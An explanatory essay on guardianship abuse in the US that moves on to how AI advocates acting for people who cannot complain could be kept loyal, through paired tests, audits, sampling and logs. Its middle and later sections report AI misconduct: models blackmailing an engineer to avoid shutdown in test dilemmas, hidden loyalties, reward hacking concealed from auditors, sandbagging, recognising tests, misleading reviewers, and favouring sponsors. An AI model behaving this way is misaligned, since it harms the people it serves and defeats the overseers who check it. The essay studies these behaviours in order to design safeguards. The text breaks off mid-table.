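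A guardian of the person decides where the ward (the person under guardianship) lives and what medical treatment she gets. A guardian of the estate controls her money. Many guardians do both. *Guardianships* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, lists rights that a ward typically loses. She may no longer be able to sign contracts, vote, marry, divorce, sell her house or decide about medical procedures.

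The ward's estate usually pays the guardian's fees and often those of two lawyers, one for the ward and one for the guardian. Public guardians serve many people who have no money and nobody else to help.

The court supervises the conservator. In California, Clark explained, a conservator had to list the ward's assets within 90 days and file accounts after a year, then at least every two years. An investigator was meant to visit on the same schedule.

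### How much abuse is there?

*Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud* (Teaster, Wood and colleagues, 2023) estimates that there are about 1.3 million adult guardianships in the United States, based on uneven reports from selected states. A common estimate of the assets involved, $50 billion, is also projected from limited data. ABC10's *The Price of Care* describes conservatorship in California alone as a $13 billion industry. That is about a quarter of the national figure, but California has only about an eighth of the country's people, so the two figures are hard to reconcile.

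Nobody knows how many guardians abuse their wards. When Teaster and colleagues surveyed state court officials, respondents from only about 14 states said they could easily count their guardianships. None of the state experts could collect figures on confirmed abuse. The evidence is often in individual case files, and most states have no formal process for complaints.

### What investigators found in the files

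In 1987, Associated Press reporters examined more than 2,200 randomly selected court files from across the country. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Analysis Yields Portrait of Elderly Wards*, judges had approved 97% of the petitions. They had little chance of spotting a bad one, because 44% of the wards had no lawyer and in 34% of the cases no doctor had given an opinion. The high approval rate could also mean that families rarely petition without good reason.

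In 2005 the Los Angeles Times studied more than 2,400 cases that California's professional conservators had handled since 1997. IRE's *Calif. conservators profit from vulnerable seniors* reports that judges had placed more than 500 seniors with for-profit conservators without the seniors' consent, at hearings that lasted minutes.

To test how states screen guardians, GAO invented two applicants, one with bad credit and one using a dead person's Social Security number. Both passed certification in Illinois, Nevada, New York and North Carolina. GAO had chosen states that required neither fingerprint checks nor lengthy training, so the test is weak evidence about stricter states. But real courts had made similar mistakes. A Missouri court put a taxi driver with a conviction for armed robbery in charge of a man with Alzheimer's disease. The driver took more than $640,000, bought a Hummer and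 kept the man in a filthy basement.

Supervision after the appointment was often no better. Associated Press' *Guardianship* (1987) reports that accounts were missing or incomplete in 48% of the files, and 13% contained nothing from after the appointment. By 2005, according to Clark, about 900 wards in San Diego had not seen an investigator for three years. In Los Angeles County, petitions had risen 38% in a decade while the number of investigators stayed the same.

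California responded by creating the Professional Fiduciaries Bureau to license professional guardians. Twenty years later, CalMatters' *‘A false front’* found that the bureau had one employee and nearly 900 licensees. In 2025, an average of more than two years passed between a complaint and the loss or suspension of a licence. The governor appointed a new chief in the summer of 2026, after the post had been empty for two years (CalMatters, 2026).

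### What the scandals leave out

GAO's 2010 study also examined 20 closed cases in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. GAO chose only cases that had ended in a conviction or a finding of liability, so they show how abuse happens but not how often. GAO's *Elder Abuse* (2016) added interviews at six state courts and eight more closed cases, but still could not determine how common abuse was. A law firm's essay, *Crisis in Conservatorships*, similarly criticizes the Los Angeles Times series, which it says ignored thousands of well-handled cases.

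The Associated Press had the best sample because it chose files at random. Missing accounts do not prove theft, and the sums in those files mostly look unremarkable. The average ward began with $97,551, and about $12,000 had been spent when the guardianship ended 3.4 years later. Guardians who reported a fee charged an average of $1,224 a year. The Associated Press concluded that most guardians were honest and that a good one can protect a ward from greedy relatives and con men. In New York City, a non-profit project that the Vera Institute of Justice founded in 2005 gives each ward a team that includes lawyers and social workers. It has helped some wards move home from institutions.

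Studying only proven abuse can also make guardianship look better than it is. Prosecutors pursue forged cheques and stolen pensions, but a guardian who pays a friend's company a fair price for services the ward doesn't need may never appear in any statistics.

### April Parks

April Parks ran a guardianship business in Las Vegas and became guardian to hundreds of people over several years (KTNV's *Disgraced former Nevada guardian sentenced to serve up to 40 years*). In 2013 she arrived at the home of Rudy and Rennie North, a retired couple, with a court order they hadn't known about. She moved them to an assisted living facility and soon sold nearly everything they owned, North told the Boulder City Review. Their daughter learned what had happened from a note on the door, Rachel Aviv reported in *The New Yorker*.

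Nevada's authorities acted only after local journalists exposed the system's failures. They began investigating Parks in 2015, and two years later a grand jury indicted her on more than 200 charges. Prosecutors said she and her associates had taken more than $550,000 from hundreds of people through overbilling and theft (Associated Press' *Ex-Appointed Guardian Admits Exploiting Wards Of The Court* (2018)). She accepted a plea deal, and in January 2019 a judge sentenced her to 16 to 40 years in prison, the Las Vegas Sun reported.

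Even with only 150 victims, the average loss would have been less than $4,000. Few families would hire a lawyer over that amount, so she could take money from many people for years. The total also leaves out losses that are hard to price, such as the heirlooms that relatives described at her sentencing.

### Britney Spears

In February 2008, a Los Angeles court put the singer Britney Spears, then 26, under a temporary conservatorship run by her father after she had gone through several public mental health crises. She tried to hire a lawyer, but the court decided that she lacked the capacity to choose one and appointed one for her. The conservatorship became permanent that year.

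Spears went on to release albums, tour the world and perform in Las Vegas for four years, while her earnings paid her father and the lawyers on both sides. Confidential records obtained by *The New York Times* show that she was objecting by 2014. She mostly hid her feelings in public, and fans who suspected something was wrong were dismissed as conspiracy theorists. In November 2020 her court-appointed lawyer told the judge that she was afraid of her father, according to Bustle.

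In June 2021 Spears addressed the court for 24 minutes. She said she had been given lithium against her wishes, and that her conservators had made her keep a contraceptive device although she wanted another baby (LBC). She had long stayed away from court because she felt nobody had listened when she last spoke there.

In 2021, a judge let Britney Spears hire her own lawyer in July, suspended her father as conservator in September and ended the conservatorship on November 12. *Judge dissolves Britney Spears' conservatorship* (Dalton, 2021) reports that her father's lawyers said he had only ever acted in her best interest. Spears had a fortune of about $60 million, so the arrangement had not ruined her. Another conservator, Jodi Montgomery, had overseen her medical and personal decisions since 2019. Montgomery worked with Spears' doctors on a plan for life after the conservatorship, which helped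 make Montgomery's own job unnecessary.

### Fees and steering

A guardian who bills by the hour earns more by doing more, and the ward cannot refuse to pay. In a Washington State case from GAO's study, a guardian hid a man's will and kept filing motions against his written wishes, which earned her $20,000 in legal fees.

Guardians can also steer a ward's money towards people close to them. CalMatters' *She directed $2.7 million from her elderly clients to her husband’s company* describes Angelique Friend, a conservator in Ventura County who often hired a home-care company her husband owned. Across six cases, the company received $2.7 million from her clients, and a judge approved every payment. One woman's payments came to nearly 80% of her assets. Friend says she followed the law, disclosed the connection and got the court's approval, but CalMatters found at least two cases in which she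 had not disclosed it.

One client's son was glad that his mother had lived at home until she died. Many people want that, but the company also earned more for every month a client stayed at home. When a decision suits both the ward and the guardian's family, an outsider can hardly tell whose benefit it was made for.

Billing for padded hours should mostly disappear with an AI advocate, since an extra hour of software costs little. But steering clients to businesses that reward the advocate could become much worse. Suppose one vendor's agent orders medicines, groceries and carers for a million people who cannot instruct it. If it favoured a pharmacy chain that pays the vendor, but only when two options were nearly equal, each choice would look reasonable on its own. The vendor would also lose a subscriber whenever someone recovered enough to manage alone, so it would have little reason to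 point out that they could.

### Control of information and visitors

Parks isolated many of her wards from their families. IRE reports that one conservator in the Los Angeles Times series suddenly put a 95-year-old woman into a care home, then kept its location from her daughter for a month. According to the bureau's investigation, another Californian, Iris Hecker, cut a 93-year-old woman with dementia off from her friends and hired people to keep her company. Hecker denies any impropriety. Isolation removes witnesses and leaves the guardian as the court's main source of information about the ward.

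This danger grows with an AI agent that answers the phone, sorts the post, keeps the calendar and writes the weekly report. It can keep a friend away without refusing her a visit, by repeatedly offering times when the ward is usually asleep, or it can reduce her worried call to "Margaret rang". But software can also keep a full record of who tried to visit and what happened, which a dishonest guardian would never do. The record would protect the ward only if somebody independent of the vendor and the guardian could read it.

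### Repeat dealings with the court

A judge may see the same professional guardians and lawyers every month but meet a ward once, if at all. Such familiarity also helped protect the trustees of Hawaii's Bishop Estate. In Ventura County, the judge sometimes questioned Friend's use of her husband's company in provisional rulings, but he approved the payments in his final orders. One lawyer's firm represented at least two of the clients, and his family trust had lent Friend $1 million. He told CalMatters that hiring the husband's company was no conflict if the court knew and approved. After the court moved the judge to other cases, several lawyers wrote a letter asking for him back, and Friend's husband signed it first.

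The Seattle Times found similar overlaps in Washington State. In one woman's case, a lawyer switched sides to represent the company that wanted to become her guardian. The company had been his client for years. These overlaps can harm wards even if nobody takes a bribe, because people tend to trust colleagues they know, and a lawyer who fights every guardian may get less work.

An AI has no personal ties to court officials, but its vendor would deal repeatedly with the courts, hospitals and councils that buy its product. An official who had chosen one system for 10,000 people would be embarrassed to discover a serious fault in it. The court might also check the AI's accounts with the same underlying model, which could miss its own mistakes.

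Having several supervisors does not solve the problem if each relies on another. California's bureau told CalMatters that courts were better placed to judge guardians, while the courts often depended on the bureau. An AI advocate would add a vendor and perhaps a separate model developer, so each party could shift blame to more of the others.

### Complaints read as symptoms

Once a court has found that someone cannot manage their affairs, their objections can look like further proof of incapacity. Vivian Steiner, a 68-year-old in Colorado, wrote to her judge that she had recovered and could leave her nursing home. He had not answered when the Associated Press reported her case in 1987. Relatives who complain may seem to be after an inheritance. One California conservator accused a ward's family of constant negativity after they objected to an unlicensed contractor, but admitted months later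 that they had been right about him.

Some complaints are symptoms of illness. People with dementia sometimes mislay things and accuse honest carers of stealing them, so a court that believed every accusation would drive good guardians away.

A language model might describe a complaint as "agitation" or "confusion", and a model that serves millions would repeat the error everywhere. But its vendor would also hold enough complaints to reveal a pattern. If 300 wards said the same company had charged them for visits that never took place, their occasional confusion would matter much less. Human regulators have missed such patterns. California's bureau received its first complaints about Donna Bogdanovich within months of licensing her in 2011. It closed a later warning because it had no contact details for the alleged victim, and revoked her licence only in 2024. She pleaded no contest to taking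 more than $1 million from her clients. An AI advocate should therefore send complaints, in the ward's own words, to someone outside the vendor who can compare them.

### When does stealing pay?

Suppose a guardian could steal $50,000. If caught, she would lose $200,000 in repayments, legal costs and future earnings. If $p$ is the chance that someone catches her, her expected gain is:

$$50{,}000 - 200{,}000\,p$$

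This is positive whenever $p$ is below 0.25. At a 10% chance of detection, her expected gain is $30,000. Most guardians would not steal at any odds, but a court must overcome this incentive to deter the rest.

Nobody knows how likely detection is, and the penalties vary widely. Parks may spend decades in prison. The guardian in Washington State who ran up $20,000 in fees received disciplinary letters and was still serving 86 people when GAO reported. Court-approved steering carries no penalty, so it is profitable even if everyone knows about it.

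The calculation changes when one company serves a million people. If it gains $50 from each of them by steering their purchases, it makes $50 million. A $200,000 penalty would not deter it even if detection were certain, so penalties have to rise with the number of people affected. However, one good technical audit could expose the steering of all million users, whereas dishonest guardians have to be investigated one by one.

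### Which reforms have evidence behind them?

Because states cannot count confirmed abuse, they cannot show that any reform has reduced it. The available evidence mostly covers individual cases and whether officials carried out the reforms.

The case for giving every ward an independent lawyer is fairly strong. Spears's conservatorship lasted more than thirteen years while a court-appointed lawyer represented her, and ended four months after she hired her own. Her public testimony and her fans' attention also helped end it. Nevada gave wards a right to a lawyer after the scandals there, and California's *AB 1194* (2021) lets them have the lawyer they prefer. But a lawyer who doesn't consult the ward is little use. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported on an 82-year-old woman whose court-appointed lawyer waived her hearing without asking her. She needed five weeks of pleading to undo the guardianship.

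Licensing guardians has a poor record when there is no money for enforcement. California's Professional Fiduciaries Bureau lists no actions against anyone from 2008 through 2010. A 2021 state law would require courts to tell the bureau when they punish a guardian, but only once legislators fund the requirement, which they have not done.

Insurance has at least returned some money to wards. A guardian may have to post a bond, under which an insurer repays the ward if the guardian causes a loss. After a secretary in Washington, D.C., stole from two wards, bond companies paid about $70,000 of the $97,000 that the court ordered. By contrast, a Colorado accountant who owed more than $2.5 million had repaid $4,366 after five years. Because insurers pay for losses, they also have a reason to check whom they cover. Vendors of AI advocates could be required to carry similar insurance, with the amount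 rising as they take on more people.

Audits can find problems, though nobody has shown how many they prevent. Minnesota has conservators file their accounts online, and specialist auditors review them. GAO's 2016 study mentions officials looking for warning signs such as unusually high fees or heavy spending on cars and restaurants. AI could do much of this work now. CalMatters' *The state says he stole millions from California seniors* describes a conservator, Gregory Oveross, who left the column for cheque numbers blank. A simple program would have flagged this, but the judge approved his accounts. Prosecutors now accuse him of stealing more than $6 million, and he has pleaded not guilty.

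Financial accounts cannot show how a ward lives, so somebody also has to visit. Most states have no programme of court visitors, and an AI agent that sends positive weekly reports would tempt courts to cancel the visits that remain. In one of GAO's cases, a Kansas social worker was a woman's guardian, landlord and therapist. He and his wife abused residents of their group home for almost two decades. Investigators came only after children on a passing school bus saw residents working naked in the fields.

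## How can an AI's loyalty be checked if its beneficiary cannot complain?

The abuse in Kansas was discovered by chance. Most products have a more dependable check, because dissatisfied customers complain, leave bad reviews or buy something else. AI developers also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. But all these signals come from users, so an agent that serves someone who cannot use it may get excellent ratings while neglecting that person.

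Suppose Arthur has had a severe stroke and can barely communicate. An AI agent runs his household on his niece's instructions, and his health insurer pays for the agent. A hospital letter offers him twelve sessions of physiotherapy, and the agent books none. His niece, who would have had to drive him there, notices only that the month was quiet, and gives the agent five stars. If the vendor trains the next version on ratings like hers, that version will be even better at making things easy for relatives. Competition would not help Arthur much either, because rival vendors would also be trying to please his niece and his insurer.

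### Mistake, bias or hidden loyalty?

The agent may have misread the letter. It may have favoured the insurer, which saves money when Arthur goes without treatment. Or it may have a hidden loyalty, meaning that a developer or an intruder has trained it to secretly favour a company, politician or government. A more capable model would probably read the letter correctly, but it could also serve the insurer more skilfully. Arthur's niece can hardly forbid a hidden loyalty if she doesn't know it exists.

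The direction of the mistakes offers a clue. Suppose a reviewer finds 20 mistakes in Arthur's file, and 17 of them saved the insurer money. If each mistake were equally likely to save or cost the insurer money, the chance of 17 or more savings would be:

$$\frac{\binom{20}{17}+\binom{20}{18}+\binom{20}{19}+\binom{20}{20}}{2^{20}} = \frac{1{,}351}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.0013$$

Careless agents mostly forget to do things, and forgetting to book treatment nearly always saves money, so a suspicious pattern of money-saving mistakes may come from carelessness rather than disloyalty. A fairer test would compare these mistakes with the ones the same agent makes when nobody profits from them.

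### Tests that change only whose interest is at stake

*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) reports this kind of comparison for eight models from eight companies. Each model advised a fictional company on whether to keep funding a research programme or a marketing campaign. The chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials the forecast fell $30,000 short, so cutting the spending could secure the bonus. In the other half the forecast already met the target. The researchers varied two sentences in the instructions so that the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. They kept the facts about the investment the same and always asked for objective advice.

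Models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget when the bonus was at stake. Those that reported to the auditor also recommended deeper cuts, by 4.3 points, perhaps because a company that is about to miss a target has some reason to save. Subtracting one from the other isolates the effect of the reporting relationship:

$$8.1 - 4.3 = 3.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

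This difference could plausibly be chance (p = 0.065). It was clearer in a follow-up with four of the models, where the cuts rose by 12.2 points when the bonus belonged to the model's own supervisor and by 4.2 points when it belonged to another executive. In a further comparison, the models decided on an equipment purchase that could not affect the bonus, and the shortfall made no detectable difference.

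Three of the eight models showed no significant bias towards the chief executive, and newer models have since replaced all eight, so the method is more useful than the numbers. A tester could give Arthur's agent the same hospital letter hundreds of times, changing only whether the insurer or a public fund would pay for the physiotherapy. If the agent booked the sessions 90% of the time when the fund paid and 75% when the insurer did, misreading the letter could not explain the gap.

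Advertisers may become another source of bias. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, clearly labelled and separate from the answers (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026)). *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when a company asks them to favour sponsors in the answers themselves. The models had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models gave the sponsored recommendation 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to users who seemed poor, and an agent with access to Arthur's bank statements could see directly how well off he is.

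*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with ten openly available models and two from OpenAI. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on the open models and from 53% to zero on OpenAI's. Arthur cannot ask for a table, and although his niece could, a vendor that earns commission has little reason to suggest it to her. A table of prices also offers no protection when the sponsored product is itself harmful. Both OpenAI models promoted a payday lender to a user in financial trouble in all 200 trials.

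Paired tests can miss disloyalty because the tester must guess which interests to vary. Nobody would think to test whether Arthur's agent favours a particular nursing-home chain unless they already suspected it.

### Auditing for a hidden objective

Researchers have practised looking for an unknown loyalty in "auditing games", in which one group plants an objective in a model and others try to find it. In Anthropic's 2025 game, a team led by Samuel Marks trained a model to seek high scores from the automated systems that rate models' answers, even by exploiting those systems' faults. For example, the model added chocolate to unsuitable recipes because it had learned that this raised its score. The team also trained it not to admit what it was doing.

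Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three could examine its training data and internal workings, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites another game in which conversation was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

Human auditors are scarce and cannot repeat the same test afresh, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator could question a model at length and then had ten guesses. With conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the model being tested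 to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Success also depended heavily on how the models had acquired their behaviours. Averaged across the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest.

Ten guesses is generous, but the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that audits from the outside mostly missed loyalties that appeared only in narrow circumstances, while checks of the training data did better.

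Arthur's family could not carry out such an audit, because the vendor holds the training data and usually the model. A trust's protector, or a court that supervises guardians, could refuse to allow an agent unless its vendor opened the data and model to an independent auditor. Even a thorough audit covers only one version of the model, so each major update would need a new one.

### How many decisions should a reviewer check?

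A reviewer can also ignore the model and look at what it did. Suppose the agent is disloyal in 2% of its decisions and the reviewer picks decisions at random. The chance that $n$ checks include at least one disloyal decision is $1-(1-0.02)^n$. For this to reach 95%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3$$

So the reviewer needs 149 checks, provided that they recognise disloyalty whenever they see it. They often won't, because hiring a slightly worse carer looks perfectly reasonable in isolation. If reviewers recognise only 30% of disloyal decisions, the chance that a check exposes one falls from 2% to 0.6%:

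$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.994} \approx 497.8$$

That makes 498 checks. At 15 minutes each, they would take about 125 hours, or three weeks of one person's work, which is far too much for Arthur alone but very little for a vendor with 100,000 clients on the same model. The sample should still include enough people like him, because an agent that favoured sponsors only when serving wealthy clients who could not speak might show almost no bias on average.

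If the reviewers also wrongly flag 5% of loyal decisions, the 498 checks will produce about 24 false alarms and three correct ones. Someone will then have to examine all 27 more closely, perhaps by running a paired test on each.

Checking a sample of decisions can also miss rare disloyalty. If reviewers make no mistakes, 149 checks have a 95% chance of catching an agent that is disloyal in 2% of its decisions, but they would usually miss one that is disloyal in one decision in 1,000. A 95% chance of catching that agent would take 2,995 checks. The one disloyal decision might be the sale of Arthur's house, so reviewers should check every large or irreversible decision and sample the rest.

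The calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone will check, but models can sometimes tell the difference. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. Reviewers should therefore choose from real decisions after the agent has made them, without the vendor knowing in advance which ones they will choose. Models' visible reasoning is also becoming a less reliable way to check what they are doing.

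### Loyalty learned from people who can complain

An agent that has served competent adults well may have learned to do what is good for people, or it may equally have learned to do whatever stops them complaining. As long as users notice bad service, the two habits lead to much the same behaviour, so an ordinary test cannot distinguish them. They would lead to different behaviour with Arthur, because he cannot complain.

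Research from 2026 gives reason to worry about this, because training often carried over poorly to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why earlier Claude models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of chats without tool use, which was enough for chatbots but did not prepare the models to act as agents.

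The researchers then trained models on thousands of dilemmas resembling the test. Misbehaviour fell on the test but not on separate audits covering other situations. Such training can mislead a tester, because the model looks safer without being much safer. Other training did carry over to different situations. A set of examples in which Claude advised a person facing a dilemma improved the test score as much as a set 28 times larger in which Claude faced the dilemma itself. Training on good reasons also worked better than training on good behaviour alone.

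OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests as one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on documents they had trained on earlier. A vendor therefore cannot use its agent's training, or its record with people who complain when their shopping is late, to infer that it will be loyal to Arthur.

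A paired test could present an agent with the same stroke patient twice, once as a man who rings the vendor whenever he is unhappy and once as a man who cannot speak. If the agent books fewer sessions for the silent man, its service to the other depended partly on the risk of complaints. The vendor should not see the test cases in advance, because it may train the agent on them and spoil the test. A good result for stroke patients would show little about babies or hens, which need their own tests.

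### A second AI paid to object

A second AI could also argue against the first. Before Arthur's agent cancels a treatment or changes his carer, the second AI would look for the strongest case that the change is bad for him, and a person would decide whether to go ahead.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that an AI reviewer gives a reasonable picture in fairly simple cases when told to be critical and to distrust existing descriptions of the work. But when an AI launches its own reviewers, it sometimes gives them instructions that lead to much softer reviews. AIs also produce write-ups that falsely persuade reviewers the work succeeded, occasionally even when the reviewer was told to look for exactly that kind of cheating. These are one practitioner's observations about technical work, but a household agent's weekly report is also a write-up of its own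 performance.

The objector should therefore get its instructions from someone outside the vendor and work from the hospital letter, the bank statement and the carer's timesheet. It should also run on a different company's model, to reduce the chance that both AIs make the same mistake.

Its fee matters too, since the company that supplies the objector will adjust it to earn more. A flat fee per objection would bury the reviewer in complaints about brands of soap. Suppose instead that the company earns $50 when the reviewer upholds an objection and pays $5 when the reviewer rejects it. An objection with a chance $p$ of success is then worth making if:

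$$50p > 5(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{11} \approx 9\%$$

A larger penalty would lead to fewer objections and more missed cases. The arrangement also depends on the human reviewer. If Arthur's niece decides which objections to uphold, the objector's supplier will soon have a reason to please her too.

### Logs and late verdicts

A river's AI advocate could publish nearly everything it does, including its instructions and every permit application it decided not to oppose. Anglers and rival campaigners could then look for a pattern in its decisions. Arthur's log would reveal his illnesses and finances, so only his reviewers should read it in full. The vendor could publish totals, such as how many physiotherapy sessions its clients were offered and how many they attended. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone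 altered the log.

A log should record actions, rejected options and payments, because an agent's explanations may leave out what matters. In an example from So and Imas, a model concluded in its reasoning that cutting a research programme would secure the chief executive's bonus, and that the bonus should not drive the decision. It then recommended cutting the programme, citing a chemist's departure and pressure on profits but not mentioning the bonus. The example does not show why the model left out the bonus, but a reviewer who saw only the recommendation would not have known that the model had considered it.

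Some beneficiaries can eventually judge the agent's choices themselves, since children grow up and a patient may recover from a coma or a manic episode. A reviewer could show the person the options as they stood at the time and ask which they would have wanted, before revealing what the agent chose.

An independent trustee could give such verdicts some force by holding back part of the vendor's fee. Withholding $5 a month for each child from age six to eighteen would add up to $720 per child, or $72 million for 100,000 children. The vendor would get the money only if enough of the grown children, or a panel acting on their evidence, found that the agent had served them properly.

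A girl can judge her agent once she grows up, but by then the model may be ten years out of date, and she may approve of the agent because it taught her what to value. Reviews from patients who recover are also an imperfect guide to how agents treat those who do not, since an agent might take better care of people who are likely to recover and be able to complain. People living in 2100 could read the log of an AI steward that acted for them, but its vendor would probably no longer exist. Animals such as hens will never be able to review their agents.

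### Duties of loyalty for AI providers

These checks need someone with the legal power to demand them and to act on the results. One proposal would make the companies behind AI systems owe their users a duty of loyalty. It builds on the American law professor Jack Balkin's argument that online companies which collect people's secrets should be "information fiduciaries", with duties like a doctor's or lawyer's. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company whose profits depend on advertising cannot be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. *AI loyalty* (2020) applied the idea to AI assistants. It noted that biased recommendations did little damage while assistants mostly played music and set reminders, but warned that conflicts of interest would become dangerous as the systems grew more capable.

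In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) would rather take control away from the companies. They expect that, by default, agents will belong to the large internet platforms and serve their business interests. They propose agents that "represent the users who operate them" and run on the user's own hardware or in a private cloud. This would require public access to computing power and to models that platforms do not own, common technical standards, and regulation to stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

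User control would protect Arthur from the insurer and the advertisers, but the user who operates his agent is his niece. If the agent served only her and ran on a computer in her house, it would also be harder for a reviewer to inspect. For people in Arthur's position, an agent that is independent of the platform must also keep records that its operator cannot hide or delete.

*Agents Aren't Agents* raises a more basic objection to treating the AI as a fiduciary. The law keeps human agents loyal partly by threatening their money, reputation and freedom, but an AI system has none of these to lose. Its loyalty is also divided, because the company that trains the model, the one that hosts it, the one that builds the product and the user all shape its behaviour. Undivided loyalty to the user would be dangerous too, because the AI would become a "henchman" that carried out illegal orders. *Governing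 AI Agents* adds that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work badly on systems that operate at enormous speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret.

This is a strong argument against suing software and a good reason to put the duty on the provider. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that the only plausible arrangement under agency law is for the provider to be the legal agent and take full responsibility for what its AI does. It also warns that providers often use their terms of service to cap their liability, require private arbitration and prevent customers from suing as a group.

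Arthur never agreed to any terms, but his niece clicked "accept" and may have given up claims that should have been his. A useful duty of loyalty would therefore name the beneficiary as well as the customer, and no contract could waive it. It would ban payments from anyone who sells to him, and require the provider to fund the random checks and keep the logs. It would also have to give someone other than his niece the right to sue, since she has not complained about anything.

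## Who may appoint and instruct an AI advocate?

Arthur's niece instructs his AI agent because she is the relative who signed up for it. If she neglects him, a court can look for someone else who knew him. Nobody alive knows the people who will be born later this century, so anyone can set up an AI advocate and claim that it speaks for them.

Elected representatives get their authority from voters, who choose them and can later vote them out. Campos (2020) points out in *Representing the Future* that people not yet born can do neither. Animals and rivers can't either, so whoever appoints an advocate for them needs some other justification.

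### Representing without an election

The political theorist Michael Saward thinks scholars have tied representation too closely to elections. In *The Representative Claim* (2006), he describes representation as a claim that somebody makes and other people accept or reject. A "maker" claims to an "audience" that a "subject" stands for an "object". The object is only an idea of some real thing, and Saward calls that real thing the "referent".

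Suppose a charity tells a river authority that its AI model speaks for the salmon, which need cold water. The charity is the maker of this claim, the model is the subject and the authority is the audience. The referent is the fish themselves, while the object is the charity's picture of them as needing cold water above all. Salmon also need clean gravel to spawn in, but the charity chose to put cold water first.

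Saward (2006), in a chapter on green politics in *Representation*, criticises theorists who write as if a careful listener could hear what nature wants. When the Australian state of Tasmania was planning to dam the Franklin River, its premier called the river a "brown, leech-ridden ditch", while campaigners portrayed it as a wild river worth saving. Saward accepts that facts limit what people can plausibly say, and that a strong scientific consensus deserves weight. But the facts still allow several portrayals, so he wants many of them to compete in public.

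People can usually answer a false claim about themselves by asking, "who are you to tell me what I want?" Saward warns that claims can also silence the people they describe, especially when a small elite controls the means of making them. *Making Representations* summarises his test of democratic legitimacy as whether an appropriate constituency accepts the claim under certain conditions. Salmon and people not yet born cannot accept or reject a claim. If the river authority finds the charity's model convincing, that shows only that the audience accepts it.

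Audiences often accept representatives whom nobody chose. Montanaro, in *Who Elected Oxfam?*, calls them self-appointed representatives. The singer Bono lobbied the leaders of rich countries to cancel poor countries' debts, and they accepted him as a spokesman for Africans who had never voted for him. Montanaro thinks such people can help groups that governments overlook. But their sense of duty may shift from those groups to the donors who pay them, so she looks for ways other than elections to authorise them and hold them to account.

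The Africans Bono claimed to represent could have disowned him, but the salmon need other people to object on their behalf. Those people need to see the AI advocate's instructions and funding, and someone with no stake in the outcome needs the power to replace it.

### Should everyone affected have a say?

Many democratic theorists hold that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a say in them. Under this "all-affected principle", a village should have a hearing about a factory across the border that will pollute its wells. The principle seems to cover people who will be alive in 2100 as well.

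The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it covers far too many people if taken literally, because almost any decision affects almost everyone a little. Suppose a town has 10,000 residents and each later generation adds another 10,000. If a proxy cast one vote for every resident of the next four generations, it would outvote the living by four to one, and whoever instructed it would control every vote. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey suggested in 2010 that people's power should be proportional to their stake in a decision, but someone would still have to estimate the stakes of people who do not yet exist.

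Campos narrows the principle to living human beings who are subject to the relevant laws. This excludes animals, rivers and the unborn, but includes every child. A baby born in 2026 would be 74 in 2100, and will need much the same water and climate as people born later. Campos therefore thinks that governments can protect future people indirectly by taking the whole lives of today's children seriously. A major advantage of this approach is that the children already exist and can one day complain. It works less well for nuclear waste, which will stay dangerous long after today's children have died, and it leaves animals dependent on human goodwill.

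Living voters can object that nobody has the right to bind them with guesses about what future voters will want. They pay the taxes and obey the laws, and they cannot question anyone from 2100 to check a guess. One reply is that living voters bind future people much more tightly, since a later parliament can repeal a law but cannot refill a drained aquifer. Another is that some interests, such as drinkable water, need little guessing. These replies justify giving an advocate a hearing, and perhaps the power to make a government explain itself, but not a veto based on a language model's prediction of what people in 2100 will prefer.

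### Who could do the appointing?

Eight kinds of people and organisations have some claim to choose or instruct an AI advocate:

| Claimant | Best argument | Conflict of interest | Who can remove them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | They know the child and usually love them | They share the child's home and money | A court |
| Courts | They hear evidence in public and don't need votes | They rely on professionals they deal with constantly | Higher courts can overrule a judge, but few judges lose their posts |
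| Elected governments | Voters chose them, and they can fund the work | The next election comes before most of the harm | Living voters |
| Independent commissioners | They can gain expertise and outlast a government | The government they criticise may set their budget | Usually parliament or ministers |
| Indigenous peoples | They know the place, and their descendants will live there | They may need income from the same land | Their own members, under their own rules |
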